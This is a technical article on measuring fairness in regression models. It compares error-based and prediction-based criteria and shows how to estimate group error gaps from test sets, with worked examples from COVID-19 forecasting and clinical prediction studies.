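Agarwal and colleagues have the developer look for the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error under the limit. They also allow a different limit for each group and error measures other than squared error. They also see the limit as a diagnostic. If no available model keeps a group's error under it, the developer needs more data on that group or more informative features. The limit has to be sensible, though, because a limit of 25 would allow an error of 1 for one group and 24 for another.

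Error parity is the strictest of the three about differences. Gursoy and Kakadiaris require the errors to have the same distribution in every group. For residuals, this means

P(Y − f(X) ≤ z | A = a) = P(Y − f(X) ≤ z | A = b) for every number z

Error parity in the residuals requires every group to have the same distribution of residuals, so if 10% of one group has a residual above $8,000, 10% of every other group must too. It therefore implies equal mean residuals, equal MSEs and equal mean absolute errors. The reverse doesn't hold. The earlier salary model, with an MSE of 25 in both groups but mean residuals of 0 and +4, meets the equal-error criterion and fails error parity. Like the equal-error criterion, error parity doesn't limit the size of the errors.

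Readers need to check which meaning of the term a paper uses. For example, Hu and colleagues use "error parity" to mean equal mean absolute errors, which is a version of the equal-error criterion.

### Testing for error parity

Gursoy and Kakadiaris turn their criterion into a two-stage test. The analyst first picks an error function and calculates it for everyone in the test set. The function can be the plain residual, its absolute value, its square or a percentage error. If several functions are plausible, they advise repeating the analysis with each.

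The first stage uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the groups' errors could all have come from one distribution. The test compares the share of each group's errors below a given value with the share in the pooled data, across all values. The better-known Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest such discrepancy and is less sensitive to the tails. The tails matter here because they contain the people with the worst predictions.

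A significant result shows that at least one group differs, but not which one or how, so the second stage compares each pair of groups on four statistics: the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether one tail is longer) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The analyst shuffles the group labels at random many times and recalculates the differences after each shuffle. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 produce a difference in means at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003. This permutation test doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which they often don't.

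Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried the method on forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021. They labeled a county White if its non-Hispanic White share of the population exceeded the national share of just under 60%, and Non-White otherwise, which gave 2,494 White and 648 Non-White counties. They examined four forecasting models and an ensemble, each with at least 44,000 forecasts, and shuffled the labels 100,000 times. Errors are percentages of the true number of cases. In the table, a positive mean error indicates underestimation, and the root mean squared errors are calculated from the rounded means and standard deviations.

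| Model | Mean, White | Mean, Non-White | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White | Root mean squared error, White | Root mean squared error, Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | +9 | +6 | 40 | 46 | 41 | 46 |
| Facebook | +30 | +16 | 39 | 46 | 49 | 49 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0 | −6 | 59 | 112 | 59 | 112 |
| Virginia | 0 | −3 | 55 | 66 | 55 | 66 |
| Ensemble | +10 | +6 | 33 | 36 | 34 | 36 |

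All five models failed the first stage at the 0.01 level. In the second stage, the means differed significantly for every model, and the variances for every model except Virginia's. Skewness differed significantly only for the ensemble, and kurtosis did not differ significantly for any model.

The Facebook row shows that error parity can reveal a gap that root mean squared error misses. The root mean squared error is about 49% in both sets of counties, so an analyst comparing only that measure would find almost no difference. But the forecasts were 30% too low on average in White counties and 16% too low in the others. Gursoy and Kakadiaris note that a county with underestimates could receive fewer health workers and supplies, or could avoid restrictions, so it isn't clear which counties were worse off.

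The ensemble's differences are small by comparison, 4 points in the mean and 3 in the standard deviation. With tens of thousands of forecasts, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so a low p-value is little evidence that a difference matters. Gursoy and Kakadiaris found that much of the ensemble's underestimation in White counties came from forecasts of zero cases.

Part of the pattern may come from their decision to drop every county-week with fewer than 100 actual new cases. A county that usually has 80 new cases a week then enters the data only in unusually bad weeks, which forecasts tend to underestimate. If the counties labeled White are smaller on average, this alone would raise their mean residual. Gursoy and Kakadiaris present the study as a demonstration, not as conclusive evidence of bias, and list the exclusion, the unreliable case counts and the debatable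 county labels among its limits.

The procedure treats a system as fair if the first stage finds no significant difference, which is too lenient. A small test set may have too few people to detect a difference.

### Criteria on predictions

Much of the fair regression literature uses criteria that compare predictions instead of errors. The most common is statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence:

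P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every number z

If the model predicts a salary above $60,000 for 30% of all people, it must do so for 30% of each group. This rule doesn't use the true value Y. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls this the strong version of the rule and contrasts it with a weak version that requires only equal average predictions across groups.

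Fairlearn recommends considering statistical parity when the recorded true values are biased, or when they are accurate but reflect an injustice. If an employer has underpaid women for years, a model that predicts their salaries accurately will reproduce the underpayment, and comparing its errors between groups won't reveal the problem. Statistical parity is also useful in practice because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, any cutoff a decision maker later applies to the predictions will select the same share of every group.

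Two other criteria do use the true value. Separation requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true value. For instance, men and women who really earn $60,000 must have the same spread of predicted salaries. Calibration within groups reverses the condition:

E[Y | f(X) = v, A = a] = v for every group a and every prediction v

Among the women for whom the model predicts $60,000, the average true salary must be $60,000, and likewise among the men.

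A model can satisfy all three criteria and still have an error gap. Suppose the average salary is 50 (in thousands of dollars) in both groups, but the variance is 4 in group A and 9 in group B. A model that predicts 50 for everyone satisfies statistical parity and separation because its predictions don't vary. It is also calibrated because both groups earn 50 on average. But its mean squared error is 4 in group A and 9 in group B. Chi and colleagues prove that a constant prediction gives equal errors if the groups share both the average outcome and the average squared outcome. Here the average squared salaries are 2,504 and 2,509, and the difference of 5 is the error gap.

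A model can also have equal errors across groups and still violate statistical parity. One that predicts every salary exactly has zero error in every group, but its predictions differ between groups whenever the salaries do. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses this point to argue for requiring equal errors, since a perfect model always meets that requirement.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves that under statistical parity the two group MSEs must add up to at least half the squared difference between the groups' average outcomes. Statistical parity gives both groups the same average prediction, c. If the average outcomes are 50 and 60, the mean residuals are 50 − c and 60 − c. A group's MSE is at least the square of its mean residual, so the sum is at least (50 − c)² + (60 − c)². This lower bound is smallest at c = 55, where it equals 25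 + 25 = 50.

Enforcing statistical parity can raise one group's error much more than the other's. Suppose the group whose salaries average 50 makes up 90% of people, the group whose salaries average 60 makes up 10%, and salaries are otherwise distributed in the same way in both. If the predictions start out perfect, reaching parity raises overall MSE least when the average prediction becomes 51 in both groups. The majority's predictions rise by 1 and the minority's fall by 9, so the group errors go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 81. This creates an error gap of 80, although the overall MSE is only 9.

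The criteria on predictions also conflict with each other. Calibration makes each group's average prediction equal its average outcome, and statistical parity makes the groups' average predictions equal, so a model can satisfy both only if the groups have equal average outcomes. Calibration and separation usually conflict as well. If the group averages are again 50 and 60, and calibrated predictions explain 75% of the variance in each group, then the average prediction for people who actually earn 55 is about 53.75 in the first group and 56.25 in the second, which violates separation. The gap arises because imperfect predictions are pulled toward each group's own average.

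Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give the general result for yes/no outcomes. If the outcome is more common in one group, no useful score satisfies any two of the three criteria unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that adding criteria doesn't solve the problem. A model can pass any finite list of them, but some further criterion will detect a difference if the groups' data differ at all. This is a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as proof of fairness, but less of a reason for despair, because the theorem covers every conceivable difference between groups, including many that harm nobody.

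### Relaxing statistical parity

Requiring full statistical parity greatly reduces accuracy when outcomes differ between groups, so researchers have looked for weaker versions. Two papers from 2026 relax it in different ways.

Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at selected points. For example, a rule might require half of each group to have a predicted salary below $50,000 but let the distributions differ elsewhere. They argue that regulators already think this way. Under European and British pay-reporting rules, employers report pay gaps at the median and quartiles, and US lending audits compare approval rates at the cutoff a lender uses. In Charpentier and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data and US crime data, constraints at a few thresholds reduced the differences there and distorted the predictions less than full parity did. Choosing the points is a value judgment,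 however. They warn that a badly chosen set can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and they recommend reporting error disparities as well.

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, compare the groups' whole distributions of predictions but allow a limited gap between them. They order each group's predictions from lowest to highest and compare predictions at the same rank, such as the two groups' medians. The user can define the gap as the average, the root mean square or the maximum of these differences.

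In a simulation with two equally large groups, they set the permitted gap, in its root-mean-square form, to half of the original one. This removed almost half the gap in the test data, at about a quarter of the MSE increase that full parity caused. Their formulas for squared error explain the figure. If the original predictions are the best possible, the increase in overall MSE is

(A's share × B's share) × (original gap − permitted gap)²

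Closing half the gap therefore costs a quarter as much as closing all of it, whatever the size of the groups.

| Permitted gap, as a share of the original | MSE increase, as a share of full parity's |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 0% | 100% |

This result concerns the gap between the groups' predictions, not their errors. In the example with average salaries of 50 and 60, reducing the prediction gap from 10 to 5 moves the majority's predictions up by 0.5 and the minority's down by 4.5. The overall MSE rises by 2.25 instead of 9, in line with the formula, but the error gap rises from 0 to 20. The trade-off therefore doesn't show how much overall MSE must rise to make the groups' errors more similar.

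### The dispute over equal errors

Chi and colleagues argue for equal errors because large accuracy gaps in systems already in use, such as face recognition, have caused public concern. Their regression example is predicting health spending, where people who depend on the predictions don't want them to be much less accurate for some groups than for others. The case for equal errors is stronger when people compete for something, such as loans. If credit scores are noisier for one group, as Blattner and Nelson found, good borrowers in that group remain at a disadvantage even when both groups' errors are under a limit.

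The main objection is that some groups are harder to predict than others even for the best possible model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for yes/no outcomes, including when the data represent every group properly and the outcome depends on the features in the same way in each group. The same holds in regression. Suppose medical costs vary unpredictably with a variance of 4 for younger patients and 16 for older ones. Under the best possible model, a group that is three-quarters young has an MSE of 7 and a group that is one-quarter young has an MSE of 13, a gap of 6 that comes entirely from the age mix.

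In that situation, equalizing the errors without adding features means making predictions worse for the first group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, consider models that predict which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error without lowering another's helps nobody. They propose minimizing the worst-group error instead, and show that the resulting model is never worse for any group than an equal-error model of the same type. If the equal-error model gives every group an error of 10, its worst-group error is 10. The lowest achievable worst-group error can't be higher than that, so the model that achieves it has an error of 10 or less for every group.

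This argument assumes that the features and the type of model are fixed. A developer who could collect better data on the harder group might lower its error without changing any other group's. Requiring equal errors gives the developer a continuing reason to do so, while a limit on each group's error gives one only until every group is under the limit. Hu and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using a training penalty that counts only how far the other groups' errors exceed the best group's, so that it favors lowering those errors toward the best group's level.

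When a decision depends on a prediction, calibration may matter more than either rule. Suppose a clinic offers extra care to patients with predicted annual costs above $10,000. One group includes more patients whose costs are very high and erratic, such as $60,000 one year and $140,000 the next. Their errors dominate the group's MSE, but they get extra care regardless. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this criticism of common error rates in classification, which depend on people far from the cutoff as well as those near it. Calibration matters for patients near the cutoff because it requires a prediction of $10,000 to correspond to the same average cost in both groups.

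Calibration and equal errors are difficult to combine. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated classifier can equalize only one kind of error between groups, and that doing so is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. In regression, a developer could likewise raise one group's MSE from 4 to match another group's 9 by replacing a random subset of the first group's predictions with that group's average. This would equalize the errors and preserve calibration, but it would discard information about the first group.

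Calibration is not sufficient by itself, though. The model that predicts $50,000 for everyone is calibrated in both groups but doesn't distinguish high earners from low ones. If a lender's predictions were calibrated but nearly constant for one group, the lender would accept or reject almost everyone in that group, whether or not they were good borrowers. This problem would show up as an R² close to zero for that group.

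## Estimating the gap from a test set

Any comparison of group errors rests on a test set, and a test set is only a sample. Another sample from the same population would give somewhat different group errors and a different gap. The gap that matters is the one among all the people the model will serve. Analysts can misjudge it because group labels are wrong or missing, or because the sample includes too few people from a group. A careful analyst works in this order:

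1. Choose the groups before looking at any errors.
2. Establish which group each person in the test set belongs to.
3. Compute each group's error on data that the developer did not use to build the model.
4. Attach an interval to each gap.
5. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

### Choosing the groups first

Suppose a model is equally accurate at every age, and an analyst tests twenty separate age bands for unusual error, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who then reports only the band that stood out is presenting noise as a finding. An analyst who wants a clean result can also make a gap disappear by moving an age boundary, for example from 60 to 65. Writing down the groups before testing prevents both kinds of selective reporting.

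The plan should also cover small groups. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts tend to exclude them or merge them into a category such as "other". Excluding a group leaves its error unknown, and merging it can hide a large error because the merged figure averages over people who may have little in common.

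### Where group labels come from

The best label for race or gender is usually the person's own report, since membership depends partly on how people identify. Labels that someone else supplies can be badly wrong. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that misclassification on COVID-19 death certificates led to a 33% undercount of deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives, compared with 3% among Hispanic people.

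Even good group labels can be recorded late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults in US primary care whose race eventually appeared in their records. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. Gosciak and colleagues also reconstructed what an analyst would have seen just after the first quarter of 2018, when the records showed race for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in that comparison.

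The early estimates were mostly too low. For instance, they understated the share of Hispanic patients who had received a standard diabetes blood test by 5.6 percentage points. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when one group's rate is subtracted from another's. For this test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but 1.3 points in the difference between two groups. The estimates were less accurate for small samples. Across more than 1,000 medical practices, 13% of the early estimates were off by over 10 points.

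Late labels can distort gaps in model error in the same way as these gaps in health outcomes. Patients with delayed labels were older and less healthy, and a model may well predict less accurately for them. If a group's MSE is 10 for the 60% with early labels and 20 for the rest, an early analysis gives 10 when the true figure is 14. The gap is then wrong unless the other group's figure is too low by the same amount.

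When labels are missing, analysts often impute them. A common method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, uses a person's name and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Each person then counts toward every group in proportion to those probabilities:

estimated group MSE = sum of (probability × squared residual) ÷ sum of probabilities

This tends to shrink a gap that depends on race itself. Suppose everyone is Black or White, half the people have an 80% probability of being Black, and the other half have a 20% probability. The true MSE is 20 for Black people and 10 for White people. The average squared residual is then 18 in the first half and 12 in the second.

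| | Calculation | Estimated MSE | True MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 12 | 16.8 | 20 |
| White | 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 12 | 13.2 | 10 |
| Gap | | 3.6 | 10 |

Although the probabilities are correct, the estimated gap is almost two-thirds smaller than the true gap, because each group's estimate includes squared residuals from the other group. The estimate would be right if people with the same probability had the same expected error whatever their race, which could happen if the model did badly in certain neighborhoods. An analyst without true race labels can't tell whether this condition holds.

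Gosciak and colleagues checked how well imputation made up for delayed race and ethnicity labels. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the method scored 93.6 at identifying Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. It significantly reduced the average error in the estimated differences between groups for three of six health outcomes. It may be better to combine imputation with true labels for a random subsample, which would show how far off the imputed gap is.

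### Gaps between areas and gaps between people

Another option is to use the income or racial makeup of the area where people live. This is easy because census data are public, but it measures a gap between places rather than between groups of people.

In *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022) looked for subgroup error gaps in the COVID-19 forecasting model that Google and Harvard built. They ranked US counties by age, gender, median income, race and population density, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the mean absolute percentage error across the quarters. They found no major concerns. They used percentages because raw errors are larger where there are more people or more infections.

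The model's methods paper, *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (2021), is more cautious. It reports that the error had a statistically significant relationship with several demographic variables, though for most subgroups only small correlations remained after adjusting for confounders. It also notes that the data were too coarse to check subgroups at the individual level, so biases could still be present.

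Counties are a coarse unit for estimating error gaps between racial groups. In Abrar and colleagues' data, the average county is 8.9% Black. The quarter of counties with the highest Black share therefore can't average more than about 36% Black (four times 8.9%), so comparing quarters largely means comparing White residents in different places.

Equal errors across areas can also coexist with a large gap between people. Suppose a model makes a prediction for each person, with these invented errors:

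| MSE | Counties that are 10% Black | Counties that are 40% Black |
|---|---|---|
| White residents | 10 | 5 |
| Black residents | 20 | 20 |
| All residents | 11 | 11 |

The county comparison shows no gap, yet Black residents' error is two to four times as high as White residents' within each kind of county. Inferring something about individuals from area averages is called the ecological fallacy. It can also suggest a gap between groups that have the same error within each area, if the model does badly for all residents of some areas. The COVID-19 model also forecasts totals for whole counties, so individual residents have no error to measure.

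Abrar and colleagues faced the same limit when they audited 36 forecasting models, because counties had not consistently collected case data by race. So they related each county's error to its racial makeup, adjusting for age, health conditions and state. Errors were higher in counties with a larger Hispanic share and lower in those with a larger Asian share. They interpret the Hispanic result as a 21.6% increase in error for each percentage point increase in the Hispanic share. That can't be right, since it would make the error in a half-Hispanic county more than 17,000 times the error in a county with no Hispanic residents. The figure makes more sense as a comparison of an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one, which extrapolates beyond almost every real county.

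### An interval for one gap

Once the groups and labels are settled, the analyst computes the errors on held-out data. If a person appears in the data more than once, all of their records should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the model has memorized that person.

The standard error of a group MSE describes how much it would typically vary from one test set to another. It equals the standard deviation of the squared residuals divided by the square root of the number of people, n. If the residuals are roughly normal with mean zero and variance σ², their squares have mean σ² and standard deviation √2 × σ². Dividing the standard error by the MSE then leaves a simple rule:

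relative standard error of a group MSE = √(2/n)

| People in the group | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 400 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% |

If no one is in both groups, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. An approximate 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The smaller group usually contributes most of the uncertainty. If both groups have an MSE of 1 and a test set has 100 people in one and 900 in the other, the standard error of the gap is 0.15. Adding people to the larger group can't bring it below 0.14, but splitting the same 1,000 people evenly would cut it to 0.09. It therefore makes sense to oversample small groups for the test set, as long as the analyst weights the groups by their true shares when computing the overall MSE.

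*Eigen-guided transformer* (Saeed and Aldera, 2026) shows what can go wrong with very small groups. Their model forecasts creatinine levels in intensive-care patients who have or are at risk of chronic kidney disease. They compared MSE across age, sex and ethnicity groups. The highest was 1.32 times the lowest, and they called the model's performance equitable.

The lowest error, 0.0087, is for a group of 10 Asian patients. With so few patients, the true MSE could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.027, assuming roughly normal residuals. The highest group error in the table is 0.0115, so the true error for Asian patients could be much lower than the other groups' errors or more than twice the highest of them. Saeed and Aldera advise caution about this group, but their headline ratio depends on it and would be 1.26 without it.

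Their comparison by sex is much more informative. The MSE was 0.0109 for 298 male patients and 0.0108 for 399 female patients, a gap of 0.0001 with a standard error of about 0.0012. Under the same assumption, the true gap is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of either group's MSE.

The group errors in the table and the paper's headline MSE also can't describe the same predictions on the same scale. An overall MSE has to lie between the lowest and highest group errors, here 0.0087 and 0.0115, but the headline MSE for the same dataset is 0.089. A quick way to catch such discrepancies is to average the group errors, weighted by group size, and compare the result with the overall MSE.

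A nonsignificant gap is also easy to misread. In *Leveraging machine learning for digital gait analysis in ataxia*, Wegner, Grobe-Einsler and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score walking difficulties from video. Ataxia is a group of disorders that impair balance and coordination, and neurologists rate patients' gait from 0 (normal) to 8 (unable to walk). Wegner and colleagues reported the root mean squared error by sex without intervals and concluded that the model showed no relevant difference in performance.

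| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 60 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.634 | 0.751 |
| MSE | 0.402 | 0.564 |
| Standard error of the MSE | 0.074 | 0.103 |

The MSE is 40% higher for women. The gap is 0.16 and its standard error is about 0.13, which gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.41. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with an MSE twice as high for women as for men. If the true errors equal those in the table, a study would need about 290 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

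### Heavy tails and repeated measurements

The √(2/n) rule understates the relative standard error when a few errors are very large, as is common with medical costs or house prices. The general formula is √((k − 1)/n), where k is the kurtosis of the residuals, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives the simple rule. With a kurtosis of 9, the relative standard error is twice as large, or 14% instead of 7% for a group of 400.

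The bootstrap does not assume a particular distribution. For a group of 59 men, the analyst draws 59 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst does the same for the women, computes the gap, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. The method also works for other measures, such as the mean absolute error or a ratio of root mean squared errors.

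The bootstrap can't account for people who are missing from the sample. Suppose one person in 200 has a squared residual of 201 and everyone else has a squared residual of 1, so the true MSE is 2. A random group of 100 people has a 61% chance of containing none of the extreme cases. If it contains none, its MSE is 1, and so is the MSE of every bootstrap sample, so the interval has zero width and excludes the true MSE. When a group is small and large misses are plausible, the interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

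Some analysts remove extreme errors. Abrar and colleagues dropped the largest 1% of forecast errors because these had too much influence on their regression. Doing this in the example would leave an MSE of 1, however large the test set was. Removing extreme errors makes an estimate more stable, but it also excludes the people for whom the model is least accurate, so a report should give the gap both with and without those errors.

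Repeated measurements also make intervals too narrow if the analyst treats them as independent. Suppose 100 people contribute three records each, and the model makes the same error on all three. Treating the 300 records as independent gives a relative standard error of 8%, but there are only 100 independent errors, so the correct figure is 14%. The gait study had repeated measurements, with 159 videos from 119 people. Abrar and colleagues' regression used 1.5 million forecasts for about 3,000 counties and assumed independent observations, which helps explain its very narrow intervals.

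The remedy is to resample people or counties, keeping all the records for each one together. Tsai and colleagues resampled both locations and prediction dates, since errors in forecasts made on the same date can be correlated. Gosciak and colleagues resampled both medical practices and patients.

### Chance gaps among many groups

The difference between the largest and smallest group errors has an additional problem. Chance makes some groups look worse than they are and others better, and this summary picks out the extremes. Suppose a test set has 500 people, every group has a true MSE of 1, and residuals are normal. The true gap is zero, but the average gap in the test set rises quickly with the number of groups:

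| Number of groups | People per group | Average largest-minus-smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.05 |

With ten groups, the highest MSE is typically about 1.3 and the lowest about 0.7, so the model's error looks nearly twice as large for one group as for another. An analyst who compares two racial groups and then ten age groups could easily conclude that the model's accuracy depends more on age than on race, even if it depends on neither.

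Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the largest-minus-smallest gap, and found that all of them overstate the true differences on average. Their remedy uses the variance of the group errors, because its bias has a simple formula:

corrected variance = observed variance of the group errors − average squared standard error

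In the ten-group example, each group MSE has a standard error of 0.2, so the observed variance averages about 0.04 across test sets. Subtracting the average squared standard error, also about 0.04, leaves a corrected variance of about zero. In a single test set the corrected variance can be negative, in which case Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

The bootstrap needs a second correction because the observed group errors already contain chance variation, and resampling adds about as much again. The analyst therefore has to subtract roughly twice the average squared standard error from the variance in each bootstrap sample. Lum and colleagues derived this for classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to a group MSE, which is also an average over people.

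They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, 95% bootstrap intervals with only the first correction never contained the true variance. When accuracy differed, these intervals contained it 60 to 68% of the time. With both corrections, the intervals contained it at least 93% of the time in every case. On real census data, uncorrected intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate varied by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

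A corrected variance shows whether errors differ among groups, but not which groups have larger errors. To identify them, an analyst has to compare particular groups and allow for the number of comparisons. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level produces about two false alarms on average even if no gap exists. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 45, which raises the multiplier in each interval from 1.96 to 3.26. In the ten-group example, a gap between two groups then has to exceed 0.92 instead of 0.55 to count as significant. Without the correction, the average chance gap of 0.61 would count as significant. Comparing each group only with all the others combined reduces the number of comparisons to ten and the multiplier to 2.81.

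The Bonferroni correction is overly cautious when groups overlap, as women and Black women do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead uses the bootstrap to calculate lower bounds that hold for all groups' disparities at once. The guarantee requires errors with an upper limit. Squared errors have none, so the analyst may have to cap them, which again understates the error on the worst predictions.

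### Combined groups

Averages by race and by sex can hide a gap between combinations of the two, often called intersectional groups. Suppose these four groups are equally large:

| MSE | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| White | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Error doesn't differ by race alone or by sex alone, but it is more than twice as high for Black women and White men as for Black men and White women. Finding this gap requires comparing combined groups, which quickly become small as more attributes are combined.

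Kolawole, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models*, combined age, race and gender to form subgroups for models that estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor. The combinations form 56 groups, with an average of 41 of the 2,315 intensive-care patients in each. For a group that size, the relative standard error of the MSE is 22% even if every patient is used for evaluation. The groups are also uneven, since 78% of the patients are White and only 40 are aged 18 to 25. Those 40 are spread over as many as ten groups, which would leave about four patients in each.

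The main article reports errors for age, race and gender separately but not for the 56 combinations. The text describes errors as slightly lower for women, but the tables show higher mean absolute errors for women in all three models, for both systolic and diastolic pressure. For the model that Kolawole and colleagues judged best, the systolic errors are 3.62 ± 4.19 mmHg for women and 3.42 ± 3.53 mmHg for men.

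The numbers after the plus-or-minus signs are standard deviations of the individual absolute errors, not margins of error. They have to be divided by the square root of the number of independent observations to give standard errors. If each patient counts as one observation, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.16, so it could be due to chance.

These results also cover only recordings that passed a signal-quality check. Kolawole and colleagues suggest that poor signals may affect some populations more than others. If so, the check removes more of those groups' difficult cases, and their errors in everyday use could be higher than those in the tables.

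### Pooling information across small groups

Analysts can get more out of small groups by combining each group's own error with information from the others. A simple version takes a weighted average of the group's MSE and the average MSE across groups. The weight on the group's own figure is

weight = variance of true errors across groups ÷ (that variance + the group's squared standard error)

Suppose the average MSE across groups is 1 and the true errors have a variance of 0.04. Two groups both have an observed MSE of 1.8, but one has 10 people and the other 400. Using the average MSE of 1 to calculate their standard errors gives:

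| People | Squared standard error | Weight on own MSE | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 1.71 |

The small group's estimate moves most of the way to the average, because an MSE of 1.8 among 10 people could easily be due to chance. The larger group's estimate hardly moves.

More elaborate methods estimate a group's error partly from the broader groups it belongs to, so an estimate for young Asian women can draw on the errors for young people, Asian people and women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* takes this approach and reports reliable estimates, with confidence intervals, for groups with fewer than 25 people. *SureMap* (2024), a related method, was more accurate still in two of three main comparisons, with the largest gains for groups with little data. The tests used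 small subsamples of large datasets and compared the estimates with each group's performance in the full data. A regression task gave similar results.

Pooling works well on average over many groups, but it can understate the error of the group an auditor most needs to find. If the true MSE of the 10-person group is 1.8, the pooled estimate of 1.13 hides most of the problem. Analysts should therefore publish the unpooled error and the group's size next to the pooled estimate. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) raises a related objection to Bayesian estimates, which pool information in a similar way. It accepts that they may be more accurate, but argues that they don't allow the same statistical and ethical assessment as a confidence interval. It proposes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests, and its experiments indicate that these metrics encourage developers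 to collect more data.

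## Finding the cause of a gap

An interval shows whether a gap could be due to chance. If it probably isn't, the analyst needs to find the cause, because a remedy that works for one cause can fail for another. More training data will help if the training set has too few people from a group, but not if the features carry too little information about them.

### Noise, model bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected squared error into three parts. The result holds for regression as well as classification.

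Suppose the salaries of people with a particular set of features have a mean of 50 (in thousands of dollars) and a variance of 4. The best possible prediction for these people is the mean, 50. A developer's model is equally likely to predict 46 or 48, depending on which people were in the training sample, so its average prediction is 47.

| Part | Average squared distance between | Value here |
|---|---|---|
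| Noise | the true values and the best possible prediction | 4 |
| Model bias | the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction | (50 − 47)² = 9 |
| Variance | the model's average prediction and its prediction from one training sample | 1 |
| Expected squared error | | 14 |

A direct calculation gives the same total. The expected squared error is 4 + 4² = 20 for a prediction of 46 and 4 + 2² = 8 for a prediction of 48, and their average is 14.

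The parts add up because each person's error is the sum of three steps: from the true value to the best possible prediction, from there to the average prediction, and from there to the actual prediction. Squaring this sum gives the square of each step plus cross products. The cross products average to zero because true values scatter around the best possible prediction, predictions scatter around their own average, and the two kinds of scatter are unrelated.

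Averaging each part over the members of a group gives the group's expected MSE, so the error gap is the difference in noise plus the difference in model bias plus the difference in variance. These differences can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Model bias | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Variance | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Expected MSE | 11 | 11 | 0 |

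The two groups have equal error, but a better model could reduce group B's error by up to 7 and group A's by at most 2. An analyst who looked for causes only after finding a gap would miss this difference.

These parts differ from the squared mean residual and the variance of the residuals, which also add up to a group's MSE. A model that predicts too high for half of a group and too low for the other half can have a mean residual of zero and a large model bias. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a tool that searches for groups with unusual errors. It sorts people by a characteristic such as age, subtracts the overall mean from their residuals, adds them up in that order, and finds the age at which the running total is furthest from zero. A similar test on the squared residuals looks for a change in spread. Debelak calls a shift in the mean residual "bias" and a change in spread "variance",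 and takes high variance in a protected group to mean that the model learned that group's features less well, but noise, which better learning can't remove, can also raise the spread of the residuals.

### Estimating each part

| Part | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Roughly, by comparing people with very similar features | Additional or more accurate features |
| Model bias | As the remainder, or by comparing models | A more flexible or better suited type of model |
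| Variance | By retraining on resampled data and seeing how much the predictions change | More training data, especially from the group with the higher variance |

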